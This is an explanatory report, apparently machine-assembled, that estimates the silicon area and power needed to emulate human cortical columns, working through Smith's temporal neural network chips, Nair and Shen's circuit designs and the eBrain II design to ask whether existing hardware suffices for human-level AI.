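# The silicon area and power needed to emulate cortical columns, and whether existing hardware suffices for human-level AI

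## Cortical columns and how the cost of copying them is counted

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it handles much of the processing for perception, language and deliberate movement. *Simple Cortex* (Di Giorgio, 2017) describes it as 2 to 4 mm thick and roughly the size of a dinner napkin. Its signalling cells, called neurons, collect input on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough input arrives within a short time, a neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre (the axon) to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite. Synapses differ in strength, the strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of memory lies in those changes.

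A human cortex has ten billion neurons or more and roughly a hundred trillion synapses, and nobody has a wiring diagram of it. This makes it hard to estimate directly how much silicon would be needed to copy it. But if the cortical sheet consists of many copies of one small circuit, an engineer can estimate the silicon needed for one circuit and multiply by the number of circuits.

### The column and its several sizes

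The idea of a repeated circuit comes from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, he lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints (Haueis 2016, *The life of the cortical column*). When an electrode went straight down, nearly every cell along its track responded to the same kind of stimulation at the same spot on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the responsive spot shifted as the electrode advanced. Mountcastle concluded that the cells are arranged in vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. His co-workers were so doubtful that they asked for their names to be left off the paper. By 1978 he had generalised the finding into a theory that every region of the cortex runs the same basic circuit and differs from other regions mainly in the input it receives. Neuroscientists still dispute whether columns are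 real functional units, partly because stained tissue shows no boundary between one column and the next, as *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains.

The theory simplifies estimates of silicon area and power, and one version simplifies them further. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur turned brain theorist, holds that some mammals are more intelligent than others mainly because they have more columns, rather than more elaborate ones. Shen and Nair (2023) base a chip design on this view in *Cortical Columns Computing Systems*. If it is right, the area and power needed to emulate a human cortex can be estimated by multiplying those for one column by the number of columns, but if columns differ more than Hawkins thinks, this gives at best an estimate based on an average column. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of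 cortical anatomy, gives some reason for caution because it reports that the number and thickness of the layers vary across the cortex.

The trouble is that "column" names at least four things of very different size.

The smallest kind of column is the minicolumn, a vertical group of roughly 100 neurons. Mountcastle introduced it in 1978, relying on a finding that a narrow cylinder of cortex contains about 110 cells almost anywhere it is sampled. Modellers like it because they can treat the group as one unit. *An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator* describes a simulator, built on reprogrammable chips, whose basic building block is a minicolumn of 100 neurons.

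Engineers use "hypercolumn" to mean a group of about 100 minicolumns that compete with one another. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel coined the word in 1974 for something more specific, a patch of visual cortex with cells for every edge orientation and for both eyes. *eBrainII* (Stathis, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2019) proposes eBrain II, a set of chips for a human-scale cortex, and estimates the silicon area and power needed per hypercolumn.

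The cortical microcircuit is the network under about one square millimetre of cortical surface. Its standard model has about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes this model as a benchmark for brain-like hardware. The model has fewer than 4,000 synapses per neuron (own arithmetic), while the same paper gives 10,000 as the realistic number. The model's count is lower because it stores only local connections, so scaling it up to a whole cortex by multiplication leaves out most of the long-distance connections.

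Hawkins's column is about as large. A blog post, *Thoughts on Hawkins’ “A Thousand Brains”* (2024), quotes the figures from his 2021 book: 100,000 neurons and 500 million synapses under each square millimetre, and 150,000 columns in a human cortex. The number of columns is derived from the cortex's surface area, with each square millimetre of a 1,500-square-centimetre sheet counted as one column. Puente and Gregorio (2016), in *CLAASIC*, a design for a cortex-inspired accelerator chip, give an area of about 1,600 square centimetres, and Di Giorgio gives 2,500, which would mean 250,000 columns.

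Hawkins has not always put the size of a column at one square millimetre either. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) give columns a diameter of 300 to 600 µm. A circle of that size has an area of 0.07 to 0.28 square millimetres, so a sheet of 150,000 square millimetres would hold between about half a million and two million columns (own arithmetic). The upper figure matches the number of hypercolumns in eBrain II, so the two camps may be describing pieces of cortex of nearly the same size, even if they disagree about what a column does.

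### How many neurons, how many synapses

Because the column counts vary so much, the totals need to be checked against anatomy. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, of which 16 billion (19%) are in the cerebral cortex. It also lists three studies that estimated the cortical number from tissue samples. One found 10 to 25 billion, another 14.7 to 32 billion and another 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and each found twofold differences between individuals. This report uses the range of 10 to 25 billion, though it comes from a single study and the true spread may be wider. The often-repeated whole-brain figure is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify it and that the published evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion.

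Synapses are harder to count, and they matter more because there are thousands of them for every neuron. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites about 100 trillion spines in the human cortex. Spines are the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, so their number is a fair guide to the synapse total. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* instead uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives about 250 trillion synapses for a cortical sheet with an area of 150,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 mm (own arithmetic).

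In the table, an asterisk marks own arithmetic. The microcircuit row assumes one microcircuit for each of Hawkins's 150,000 square millimetres.

| Unit | Units in a human cortex | Neurons per unit | Synapses per unit | Total neurons | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's column | 150,000 | 100,000 | 500 million | 15 billion* | 75 trillion* |
| Cortical microcircuit (Kurth and colleagues) | 150,000* | 80,000 | 300 million | 12 billion* | 45 trillion* |
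| Hypercolumn in eBrain II (Stathis and colleagues) | 2 million | 10,000* | 1 million stored entries* | 20 billion* | 2 trillion stored entries* |
| Anatomical estimates | – | – | – | 10–25 billion in one study, 7.2–32 billion across three | about 100 trillion (spines), about 250 trillion (density)* |

The neuron totals agree fairly well, but the synapse totals differ by a factor of more than 100. The lower total is deliberate. eBrain II models each minicolumn as a single unit, on the grounds that its 100 neurons fire in much the same way, so one stored entry represents many biological synapses. Whether this simplification is reasonable or loses something essential is a question for neuroscience, and the answer will probably affect the hardware estimate more than any choice of chip.

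### What makes a chip large or power-hungry

Area depends first on how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. That density rises with each technology node, a generation of chip manufacturing labelled 28 nm or 7 nm, for example. The labels once described a physical dimension, but on recent nodes they are closer to brand names. A smaller node also lowers the energy of each operation, but by less. Stathis and colleagues laid out their circuits at 40 nm and scaled the results to 28 nm, multiplying area by 0.5 and power by 0.71. Each square millimetre at 28 nm therefore gives off about 1.4 times as much heat as at 40 nm (own arithmetic). As a result, a cortex that would fit on a given area of silicon may still be too hot to run there.

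A brain-like chip mostly stores synaptic state, meaning the values, such as connection weights, that a synapse must keep between uses. On-chip memory, usually SRAM, sits next to the logic and is fast, but a standard cell takes six transistors per bit. DRAM, which is normally on separate chips, needs one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it fits far more into the same area. However, moving a bit between chips takes much more energy than moving it across one. eBrain II places custom DRAM directly on top of the logic to shorten the distance, but Stathis and colleagues found that memory still used more energy than any other part of the design.

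A chip uses power both when its circuits switch and when they are idle. Each time a transistor circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the supply voltage. Idle transistors also leak current. A designer can stop most of this leakage by cutting the supply to idle blocks (power gating), but an SRAM block loses its contents without power. DRAM also uses power when idle, because its capacitors drain and the chip must keep rewriting them. Storing a hundred trillion synapses in either type of memory therefore takes power even when the synapses are mostly silent.

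### The two formulas

With these terms in place, the area estimate takes one line:

total area = (columns × synapses per column × area per synapse ÷ time-multiplexing factor) + wiring

Time multiplexing means using one fast circuit to do the work of many slow neurons in turn. This is possible because neurons operate over milliseconds and transistors over nanoseconds. A direct implementation, which has a separate physical circuit for every model neuron and synapse, has a multiplexing factor of 1.

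The formula should divide only the area of the logic by the multiplexing factor. Many synapses can share the same logic, but each still needs memory for its own weight, so multiplexing does not reduce the area of the synaptic state.

Wiring is the least settled part of the estimate. Several kilometres of axons and dendrites run under each square millimetre of cortex, and a flat chip has no room for that many dedicated wires. Puente and Gregorio found connectivity the hardest part to scale in their design, in which one column might need links to tens of thousands of others. So they sent spikes as addressed packets over a shared network, much as computers send messages over the internet.

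The matching estimate for power is:

total power = (synaptic events per second × energy per event) + idle power of stored state

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Simulators are usually compared by energy per event, but not all published figures separate active from idle power as the formula does. Kurth and colleagues divide all the energy their computer used by the number of events, so their figure already includes idle power, and adding it separately would count it twice.

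### A worked example: one square millimetre

A single cortical microcircuit, covering one square millimetre of cortex, has 300 million synapses. The area needed to implement it directly can be estimated from a small digital circuit reported by Shen and Nair, which has 270 inputs and 25 neurons, hence 6,750 synapses, on 0.054 square millimetres, or 8 square micrometres per synapse. Their group also found that area and power grow in proportion to the number of synapses over the sizes they tried. This gives some support for scaling up, but the relationship may not hold from thousands of synapses to hundreds of millions. At 8 square micrometres each, 300 million synapses need 2,400 square millimetres before any wiring between columns (own arithmetic, like the other totals in this example). That would fill three of the largest ordinary chips, which measure about 800 square millimetres each.

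Time multiplexing reduces the logic area by using each circuit for many computations in turn. The small circuit finishes a computation in 17.5 nanoseconds, while the microcircuit model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, more than 5,000 times longer. A factor of 1,000 therefore seems modest, and it brings the logic down to 2.4 square millimetres. The weights also need memory, and eBrain II fits about 50 million bits of DRAM into a square millimetre at 28 nm. If each synapse keeps 8 bits, an assumption made for illustration, the state takes up 48 square millimetres, 20 times the area of the logic. If each synapse keeps 192 bits, as every stored entry does in eBrain II to support learning, the state takes up about 1,150 square millimetres in a single layer of DRAM.

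So the same piece of cortex needs 2,400, about 50 or about 1,150 square millimetres of silicon, depending on how the designer divides the work and how much each synapse must store. The lower two figures also hold only if the memory can deliver the weights quickly enough, which is a demanding requirement.

A measurement by Kurth and colleagues gives a starting point for estimating power. They ran the microcircuit on one ordinary server with 128 processor cores, somewhat faster than real time (the speed of the biological circuit), using 0.33 microjoules per synaptic event. If each synapse receives three spikes a second, 300 million synapses produce 900 million events a second, and the formula gives about 300 watts. The server's total power use allows a rough check. It drew 0.2 kilowatts at rest and another 0.33 while simulating, and it needed 0.67 seconds for each second of biological time,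 so it used about 355 joules per second of biological time. The assumed firing rate was a little low, but the estimate is roughly right.

Multiplying 300 watts by 150,000 columns gives 45 megawatts for a cortex, the output of a small power station. This figure is for general-purpose processors running general-purpose software. Chips designed for the task can use far less energy, but to bring the total down to 20 watts, they could use only about 0.15 picojoules per event, some two million times less than the server did.

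### Three questions that share one set of numbers

People often use estimates like these in arguments about artificial intelligence without distinguishing between emulating a cortex, running a human-level AI and training one. The amount of hardware needed for each may differ by many orders of magnitude.

Emulation means reproducing the workings of a neural circuit at a chosen level of detail, and not only its outputs. The two formulas estimate the hardware needed for emulation, and the level of detail enters them through the number of synapses and the state that each one keeps. Human-level AI requires only functional equivalence, which means performing the same tasks as a circuit or brain by any method. A pocket calculator, for example, does the same long division as a clerk without reproducing the workings of the clerk's brain. Puente and Gregorio say explicitly that the theory behind their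 chip aims to take inspiration from the cortex and not to mimic it. The hardware needed for emulation is therefore a poor guide to the minimum needed for human-level AI. There may be methods that evolution never found and that need much less hardware. It is also possible that nobody will find such a method, or any method at all, in which case even a large enough machine would have nothing suitable to run.

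The hardware needed to run a system is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites estimates of the brain's raw computing power that range from 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so on those estimates a thirty-year-old's brain has performed between 10^22 and 10^25 operations (own arithmetic). A machine that only matched the brain's rate could run an already trained mind in real time, but would need the same thirty years to train one from scratch by the same method. Training one in three months would take about 120 times the hardware.

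Copying an adult cortex would require knowing the strength of every synapse in it, and no one can read those out of a living human brain. An emulation that started from a blank cortex would have to learn. Shen and Nair regard continuous learning as an advantage of cortical columns, which, unlike today's neural networks, do not separate training from use. But continuous learning places greater demands on the hardware, because a synapse that learns must be writable at any moment and usually has to store more than its weight.

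The claim that existing hardware suffices for human-level AI means only that the hardware could run such an AI if the right software were known. The AI could use any amount of electricity, and the claim could be true even if nobody could afford to train the AI or knew how.

The usual benchmark is the brain's own power consumption of roughly 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25. This is slightly generous for a cortex on a chip, since the 20 watts also power the four fifths of the brain's neurons that lie outside the cortex. The benchmark measures efficiency, not whether existing hardware suffices for human-level AI. If a building full of existing processors could do everything a person can do while drawing 20 megawatts, the hardware would suffice even though it used a million times as much power as the brain.

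## One logic circuit per synapse: James Smith's estimate and the circuits that test it

The figure of 8 square micrometres per synapse comes from research that builds on the work of James E. Smith, a computer architect, emeritus at the University of Wisconsin and adjunct at Carnegie Mellon University. Smith wants to find out how the neocortex computes and then build the same scheme directly in silicon. In *A Temporal Neural Network Architecture for Online Learning*, Smith (2021) estimated that a single chip could have four times the computing power of the neocortex. If that were right and his model kept everything that matters about neurons, hardware would have stopped being an obstacle to human-level AI years ago. The estimate, which takes up less than a page, depends on an unusual kind of network.

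### How a temporal neural network computes

Many spiking network models represent a number as a firing rate, so a strongly stimulated neuron fires often. A temporal neural network represents it as the time of a single spike, so a strongly stimulated neuron fires early. Smith argues that a rate code needs roughly ten times as many spikes to carry the same information, and is therefore slower and uses more energy.

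Spikes pass through the network in volleys, with at most one spike per line in each volley. Each volley is modeled on the gamma cycle, a cortical rhythm that repeats 50 to 100 times a second and leaves a window of 5 to 10 milliseconds for each wave of spikes. *A Neuromorphic Paradigm for Online Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) cites experiments in which neurons repeated their spike times to within 1 millisecond. At that precision, a window fits only 5 to 10 distinguishable spike times. Nair, Shen and Smith (2020), in *Direct CMOS Implementation of Neuromorphic Temporal Neural Networks for Sensory Processing*, conclude that 3 to 4 bits of precision are enough, and a 3-bit weight needs only a small circuit.

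Each synapse stores its weight *w* as a small whole number. When a spike arrives, the synapse begins to add to the neuron's total, one unit per time step, until it has added *w* units. It then holds that level until the end of the cycle. With *t* counted from the arrival of the spike, the contribution is:

ρ(w, t) = 0 for t < 0; t + 1 for 0 ≤ t < w; w for t ≥ w

The neuron sums these ramps over all its synapses and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. In one of Smith's examples, the threshold is 6 and the largest weight is 4. A neuron with three full-weight synapses that all receive spikes at time 0 reaches a total of 3 at time 0 and 6 at time 1, so it fires at time 1. With only two such synapses, the total reaches 6 at time 2, and with one it never reaches 6. The better the incoming pattern matches the weights, the earlier the neuron fires. If each synapse added its full weight in one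 step, the first two neurons would both fire at time 0. Smith also simulated this simpler neuron, and its error rate was more than twice as high.

A column in this scheme is a grid of synapses, called a crossbar, in which each of *p* input lines crosses each of *q* neurons. A winner-take-all circuit lets through only the earliest spike from the neurons, so the output line that carries a spike identifies the stored pattern nearest to the input. Smith calls this a column because he thinks its scale and abilities are roughly those of a biological column, but he does not claim that the internal wiring is the same.

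A local learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, sets the weights. Each synapse adjusts its weight using only the weight's current value, the time of its input spike and the time of its neuron's output spike. The weight rises if the input came before the output or at the same time, and falls if the input came later or if the neuron fired without any input at that synapse. If an input arrives and the neuron doesn't fire, the weight rises slightly, so that a neuron with low weights cannot stay silent permanently. Over many inputs, each neuron's weights settle near the average of one cluster of similar patterns. Unlike the usual training method for deep networks, this rule doesn't require sending error signals backwards through the network, so the network can learn while it is in use.

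Smith simulated such networks in software on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and showed them each image once. The error rate of all three versions fell well below 10% within the first 4,000 images. In another run, he flipped every image after the first 20,000 along its diagonal, and the networks recovered within 3,000 to 10,000 more images. An online version of conventional training needed a sequence about 100 times as long to reach the same error rates. These results are good evidence that the networks learn an easy task quickly, but not that a larger network of the same kind would think.

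### A million neurons per chip, 25,000 chips per cortex

Smith has a direct implementation in mind, with even a separate wire for each connection. The chip's clock marks the model's time steps, so a spike that comes three clock cycles into a volley simply is the number three. His estimate, in orders of magnitude, goes as follows:

- 100 synapses per neuron × 500 transistors per synapse = 50,000 transistors per neuron
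- 100 million transistors per square millimetre × 500 square millimetres = 50 billion transistors per chip
- 50 billion ÷ 50,000 = 1 million neurons per chip
- 25 billion neurons in the neocortex ÷ 1 million = 25,000 chips

Smith's estimate includes only synapses because they outnumber all other parts by about 100 to 1. His neuron total is at the top of the anatomical range of 10 to 25 billion. Smith calls the 25,000 chips a large number but not an infeasible one. Together they would cover 12.5 square metres (my calculation).

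Then he brings in speed. The biological gamma cycle runs at about 100 Hz at most, while he puts a silicon version, conservatively, at 10 MHz. If a designer can exchange area for speed at a constant rate, the two systems compare like this:

(1 million neurons × 10 million cycles per second) ÷ (25 billion neurons × 100 cycles per second) = 4

On this measure the 25,000 chips shrink to a quarter of one. Smith attaches four caveats, three of which count against the result.

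A single chip could emulate the whole neocortex only by time multiplexing, running 25,000 groups of a million neurons in turn. Smith expects the overhead of each switch to be prohibitively high, and concludes that a direct implementation will probably stay on a single task for long periods. For sensors that must use little power, he instead suggests a slow clock and circuits that leak very little current.

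The estimate also leaves out the wiring between columns. In a direct implementation, switches would have to set up fixed paths of controlled length before the network starts to run, and Smith thinks the switches and wiring could easily take up as much area as everything else. As a third caveat, he expects the clock signals to use an extremely large amount of energy unless designers switch the clock off in idle parts of the chip. Every unit of delay in the model needs a flip-flop, a one-bit storage circuit that the clock drives on every cycle, and the brain has no counterpart to these circuits.

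The fourth caveat favours silicon. Biological neurons and synapses are unreliable, so the neocortex has many spares. A chip with reliable parts might do the same work with several times fewer, though nobody knows how many fewer. A tenfold reduction would greatly lower the estimate, but some of the apparent redundancy may do useful work.

### What area times speed leaves out

The first number to question is the 100 synapses per neuron. *Neuromorphic Online Clustering and Its Application to Spike Sorting* (2025) gives the biological number as thousands, and Kurth and colleagues regard 10,000 as realistic. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, Smith's chip holds 10,000 neurons instead of a million, and the ratio drops from 4 to 1/25 (own arithmetic). Twenty-five chips would still be remarkably few for a neocortex, so this correction alone does not refute the argument.

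Memory is a much bigger problem. The chip has 100 million synapses, which at 3 bits each hold 37.5 megabytes of synaptic state. The neocortex in Smith's estimate has 2.5 trillion synapses, or about 0.94 terabytes. To keep up with the biological cycle, a single time-multiplexed chip would have to load all of it every 10 milliseconds, at about 94 terabytes a second, and replace its entire contents every 400 nanoseconds (own arithmetic, like the other numbers in this paragraph). If the network is learning, the chip also has to write back the changed weights, which could double the traffic. Even without learning, the rate is several times what a current AI accelerator can read from its own memory. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, the 25 chips would together need about 9,400 terabytes a second.

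Area times speed includes none of this, because it multiplies neurons by cycles as though a circuit could switch from one neuron to another without overhead. The weights must also be stored while they are off the chip. At the DRAM density of eBrain II, about 50 million bits per square millimetre, 2.5 trillion 3-bit weights would fill 150,000 square millimetres, or 300 chips of the size Smith assumes (own arithmetic). Smith concedes in his first caveat that switching adds substantial overhead. The traffic figure measures that overhead, and it seems large enough to rule out the factor of 4 for any real chip.

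A defender of the estimate could reply that most synapses are idle most of the time. *Catwalk* (Lister, Vellaisamy and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a small subset of a neuron's inputs carry spikes in any one cycle, and proposes a neuron circuit that gathers the active inputs together to save area and power. The same sparsity could reduce memory traffic. If each synapse receives three spikes a second and there are 100 cycles a second, each cycle needs only about 3% of the weights, and the traffic for 2.5 trillion synapses drops to roughly 3 terabytes a second (own arithmetic). Learning would add to this traffic, because the rule also weakens the silent synapses of any neuron that fires.

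The reply is good, but it describes a different machine. A chip that fetches only the weights it needs must have addressable memory and logic for finding the right entries. Smith's figures for area and speed do not apply to it, because they are for an array of fixed synapse circuits that all work at once.

### The circuits that Nair, Shen and Smith designed

Smith's 500 transistors per synapse was a round guess. *A Microarchitecture Implementation Framework for Online Learning with Temporal Neural Networks* (Nair, Shen and Smith, 2021) replaced it with a design worked out gate by gate in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips.

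Their synapse is a 3-bit counter that both stores the weight and reads it out. When a spike arrives, the counter counts down by one per clock cycle and emits a 1 each time until it reaches zero. It then wraps round to its highest value and keeps counting down until it returns to its starting weight. An adder in the neuron body sums the 1s from all the synapses, which produces the ramps. A full cycle takes 15 clock ticks: 7 for the possible arrival times, 7 for the readout and 1 for learning. The weight never leaves the synapse, so the chip needs no separate memory for weights. This saves energy as long as each circuit represents one synapse, but the design has no fast way to load a different set of weights.

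For a column with *p* inputs and *q* neurons, they derived two scaling equations:

gates = 102pq + 8q log₂p + 44q + q²

time per volley = 90 log₂p + 60 gate delays

The first term dominates the gate count. Of its 102 gates per synapse, 61 store and read out the weight, 36 carry out the learning rule and 5 belong to the neuron's adder. At four transistors per gate, the conversion Nair and colleagues used in their 2020 paper, a synapse needs about 400 transistors (calculated for this report), so Smith's guess was slightly cautious. The time per volley grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so each doubling adds only 90 gate delays. Neither equation includes wiring between columns.

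Nair and colleagues then ran the designs through synthesis, in which software builds a circuit from a library of standard gates and calculates its area, power and delay. At the old 45 nm technology node, a column with 64 inputs and 8 neurons took 0.05 square millimetres and 0.25 milliwatts. One with 1,024 inputs and 16 neurons took 1.65 square millimetres and 7.96 milliwatts. The gate equation predicts 1.67 million gates for the larger column (own arithmetic), close to the 1.64 million from synthesis.

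The larger column can process a volley in 42.3 nanoseconds, or about 24 million a second, more than twice the rate Smith assumed. That speed assumes the fastest clock the circuit allows, about 355 MHz, whereas the 7.96 milliwatts is the power at a clock of 100 kHz. Multiplying that power by the time per volley would give a lower energy per volley than any chip would achieve.

Their 2020 paper also describes a complete small network, with 315,000 synapses in two layers. At 7 nm it would occupy 1.54 square millimetres, draw 7.26 milliwatts and classify a handwritten digit in 9.34 nanoseconds. Nair and colleagues scaled these figures from their 45 nm results (32.61 square millimetres, 154 milliwatts and 43 nanoseconds) rather than synthesising the network at 7 nm. They divided area and power by the ratio of transistor densities, 85 to 4, and delay by the square root of that ratio. This method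 is reasonable for area but less reliable for power, because energy per operation has fallen more slowly than transistor size. The network recognised 93% of digits after fewer than 30,000 training images. An earlier temporal network reached 97%, but used more than 100 times as many synapses and 40 million training inputs.

### From one column to a cortex

The figure of 8 square micrometres comes from a table of 7 nm results in Shen and Nair's 2023 chapter. The table relies on nine custom circuit blocks from *TNN7* (2022), which were designed with a predictive design kit, a research model of a typical 7 nm process rather than any factory's actual one. Using these blocks instead of standard gates cuts area by 28% and power by 14% on average. *A Custom 7nm CMOS Standard Cell Library for Implementing TNN-based Neuromorphic Processors* (2020) describes an earlier set of blocks for the same kit.

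That figure comes from the largest column in the table, which sorts the outlines of written words into 25 groups. The column draws 39 microwatts, or 5.8 nanowatts for each of its 6,750 synapses (own arithmetic).

Most of those 5.8 nanowatts are probably leakage. Venkatachalam, Vellaisamy and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI Temporal Neural Networks (NeuTNNs)*, laid out the same column with the same custom blocks, and the column's leakage alone came to 40.3 microwatts. The 5.8 nanowatts are therefore close to the idle power per synapse in the power formula, and the energy of synaptic events would have to be added.

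The table below sets the designs side by side. An asterisk marks own arithmetic.

| Design | Basis | Synapses | Area | Power | Area per synapse* | Power per synapse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip in the estimate by Smith | assumed density | 100 million* | 500 mm² | – | 5 µm² | – |
| Largest column of Nair and colleagues | 45 nm, synthesised | 16,384* | 1.65 mm² | 7.96 mW | 101 µm² | 486 nW |
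| Two-layer network of Nair and colleagues | 7 nm, scaled from 45 nm | 315,000 | 1.54 mm² | 7.26 mW | 4.9 µm² | 23 nW |
| Largest column of Shen and Nair | 7 nm, predictive | 6,750 | 0.054 mm² | 39 µW | 8.0 µm² | 5.8 nW |
| Multi-layer digit network of Venkatachalam and colleagues | 7 nm, predictive, laid out | 3.1 million | 13.92 mm² | 10.96 mW (leakage only) | 4.5 µm² | 3.5 nW |

The areas at 7 nm agree within a factor of two, and Smith's assumption falls within their range. The power figures vary much more. Even at 45 nm, Venkatachalam and colleagues report leakage of about 2.9 microwatts per synapse for the word-outline column (own arithmetic), six times the total power per synapse that Nair and colleagues found for their column. The two groups used different gate libraries, and leakage depends heavily on the library. None of these numbers comes from a manufactured chip.

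With that caution, the 2023 column can be extrapolated to a whole cortex. At 8 square micrometres and 5.8 nanowatts per synapse, the 2.5 trillion synapses in Smith's estimate would need 20 square metres of silicon and about 14 kilowatts. A cortex with 100 trillion synapses, close to the number of spines in a human cortex, would need 800 square metres, or 1.6 million chips of 500 square millimetres, and about 580 kilowatts (own arithmetic throughout). If Smith is right that the wiring could need as much area as the rest, these areas could double.

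A small data centre could supply 580 kilowatts, so power does not rule the machine out. Silicon area is a harder problem, and connecting 1.6 million chips is harder still. The power is about 29,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and nearly all of it is leakage from idle circuits. To fit within 20 watts, a machine with 100 trillion synapses could draw only 0.2 picowatts per synapse, active or idle (own arithmetic). Because idle synapses leak as much as active ones, giving every synapse its own logic is a poor way to approach the brain's efficiency at this scale.

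The largest column circuit in the 2023 table has 25 neurons, while each of Hawkins's 150,000 columns has about 100,000, so one circuit can't stand for one column. Treating them as equivalent would give a much smaller total for a whole cortex, just 8,100 square millimetres and 6 watts (own arithmetic), which is less power than a brain uses. Shen and Nair call their circuit a mini-column to distinguish it from the cortical column they hope to build. Their planned cortical column combines five different types of mini-column, three to keep a map of the object that the sensor is exploring and two to choose actions. That design was still unfinished in 2023.

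The designers claim to be building far less than a cortex. Nair and colleagues aim for single-purpose sensory processors that take up a few square millimetres and use a few milliwatts. Shen and Nair aim for wearable devices and describe a silicon neocortex as a distant ideal. These aims follow from the design, because a circuit with fixed connections and no way to swap its weights suits a single, permanent task, such as telling a normal heartbeat from a heart attack. At that size, leakage power is in the microwatts and the wiring between columns is short or absent. The finished networks also pass information only from input to output, so they keep no running model of what they have sensed.

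### Active dendrites and maps

Venkatachalam and colleagues tried to supply some of what was missing with the circuits they presented in 2026. They replaced the simple neuron, which adds up all its inputs at one point, with a neuron that has active dendrites. Each dendrite has several segments, and each segment works like one of the older neurons, with its own synapses and its own pattern to recognise. The dendrite passes on the response of its most active segment. Proximal inputs, which are near the cell body, are necessary for the neuron to fire. Distal inputs, which are farther out, carry context and let the neuron fire earlier when that context fits.

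On MNIST, a single layer of these neurons reached 95% accuracy with 2.5 million synapses. Venkatachalam and colleagues compare this with Smith's largest network, which has 3.1 million synapses and, by their account, reached nearly 94%. Shen and Nair had credited a network of the same size with 99%. The 2026 paper does not explain this discrepancy, which does not affect the area or the leakage but makes the earlier accuracy claims harder to rely on.

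The new design tools can also prune a network by removing synapses with small weights. Across 12 time-series tasks, with signals from sources such as accelerometers and heart monitors, pruning removed 35% of the synapses on average and reduced area and leakage by about as much. For the digit network, it removed 46% of the synapses and cut the area from 11.15 to 6.15 square millimetres, while accuracy rose slightly to almost 96%. Venkatachalam and colleagues put the general saving at 30 to 50%.

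However, pruning saves area only if the tools leave the pruned synapses off the chip, and the chip then can't learn as it runs, which is one of the main attractions of the whole approach. If the tools instead keep the circuits and set their weights to zero, the chip can still learn and its activity uses less energy, but it is no smaller. Halving the synapses would in any case only reduce the area needed for a cortex from 800 square metres to 400.

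The more ambitious part of the work concerns reference frames. In Hawkins's theory, a cortical column keeps a map of each object it has learned, with features attached to locations, and tracks where on the map the sensor is. The idea is based on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that support navigation. *NeRTCAM* (2024) had proposed building the place-cell part of a reference frame from content-addressable memory, which finds an entry by its contents rather than its address. Venkatachalam and colleagues instead built it from neurons with active dendrites, in three groups with a total of 100 neurons and 1.23 million synapses. At 7 nm it takes 9.12 square millimetres and leaks 7.26 milliwatts.

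This circuit has to learn 40 environments, each a 30-by-30 grid of squares with features at certain locations, then work out where it is when placed in one of them and navigate to a target. An earlier paper by Smith provides the evidence that the design can do this, and the 2026 paper adds the area and leakage of the hardware. The power figure again excludes the energy used by activity, and the clock runs at 100 kHz. The tools do not check that the final layout matches the intended circuit, so an expert still has to. Complete reference frames, which include the parts that track location and identify objects, are still in development.

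The size of the new neurons matters most for the cortex estimate. Each has about 12,300 synapses, which is in line with biology and more than 100 times the number Smith assumed in 2021. At 0.09 square millimetres per neuron, a 500-square-millimetre chip would hold about 5,500 of them instead of a million, and matching the 25 billion neurons in Smith's neocortex estimate would take about 4.6 million chips (own arithmetic).

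## eBrain II, a design for a human-scale cortex on custom memory chips

eBrain II stores the synapses in dense memory with a small amount of logic underneath, so one set of arithmetic circuits processes a million stored entries in turn. This avoids the idle logic of a direct implementation. Stathis and colleagues, chip designers and brain modellers based mainly in Stockholm and Kaiserslautern, claim that a human-scale cortex model running in real time is feasible and affordable on such hardware, at about 3 kilowatts. They expect the same model to need about 3 megawatts on graphics processors (GPUs). They also hold that ordinary deep networks can't reach the cognitive abilities of brains, but the hardware estimate doesn't depend on that opinion.

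### How the model learns

eBrain II is designed to run the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN). Anders Lansner, one of eBrain II's designers, introduced the model with a colleague in the late 1980s. Al Hafiz, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *A Reconfigurable Stream-Based FPGA Accelerator for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks*, describe a hypercolumn as encoding one attribute of the input, with a minicolumn for each value the attribute can take. If the attribute is the angle of an edge, one minicolumn might stand for vertical and another for horizontal.

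The network learns from how often units are active together. Let p_i be the fraction of the time that input *i* is active, p_j the same for minicolumn *j*, and p_ij the fraction of the time that both are active. The weight of the connection and the bias of the minicolumn are then:

w_ij = log(p_ij ÷ (p_i × p_j))

b_j = log p_j

Suppose that *i* and *j* are each active 1% of the time. If they are unrelated, they are active together 0.01% of the time, and the weight is log 1 = 0. If they are active together 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as by chance, the weight is about 3.9 in natural logarithms. If they are active together a tenth as often as by chance, the weight is about −2.3, so activity in *i* counts as evidence against *j* being active.

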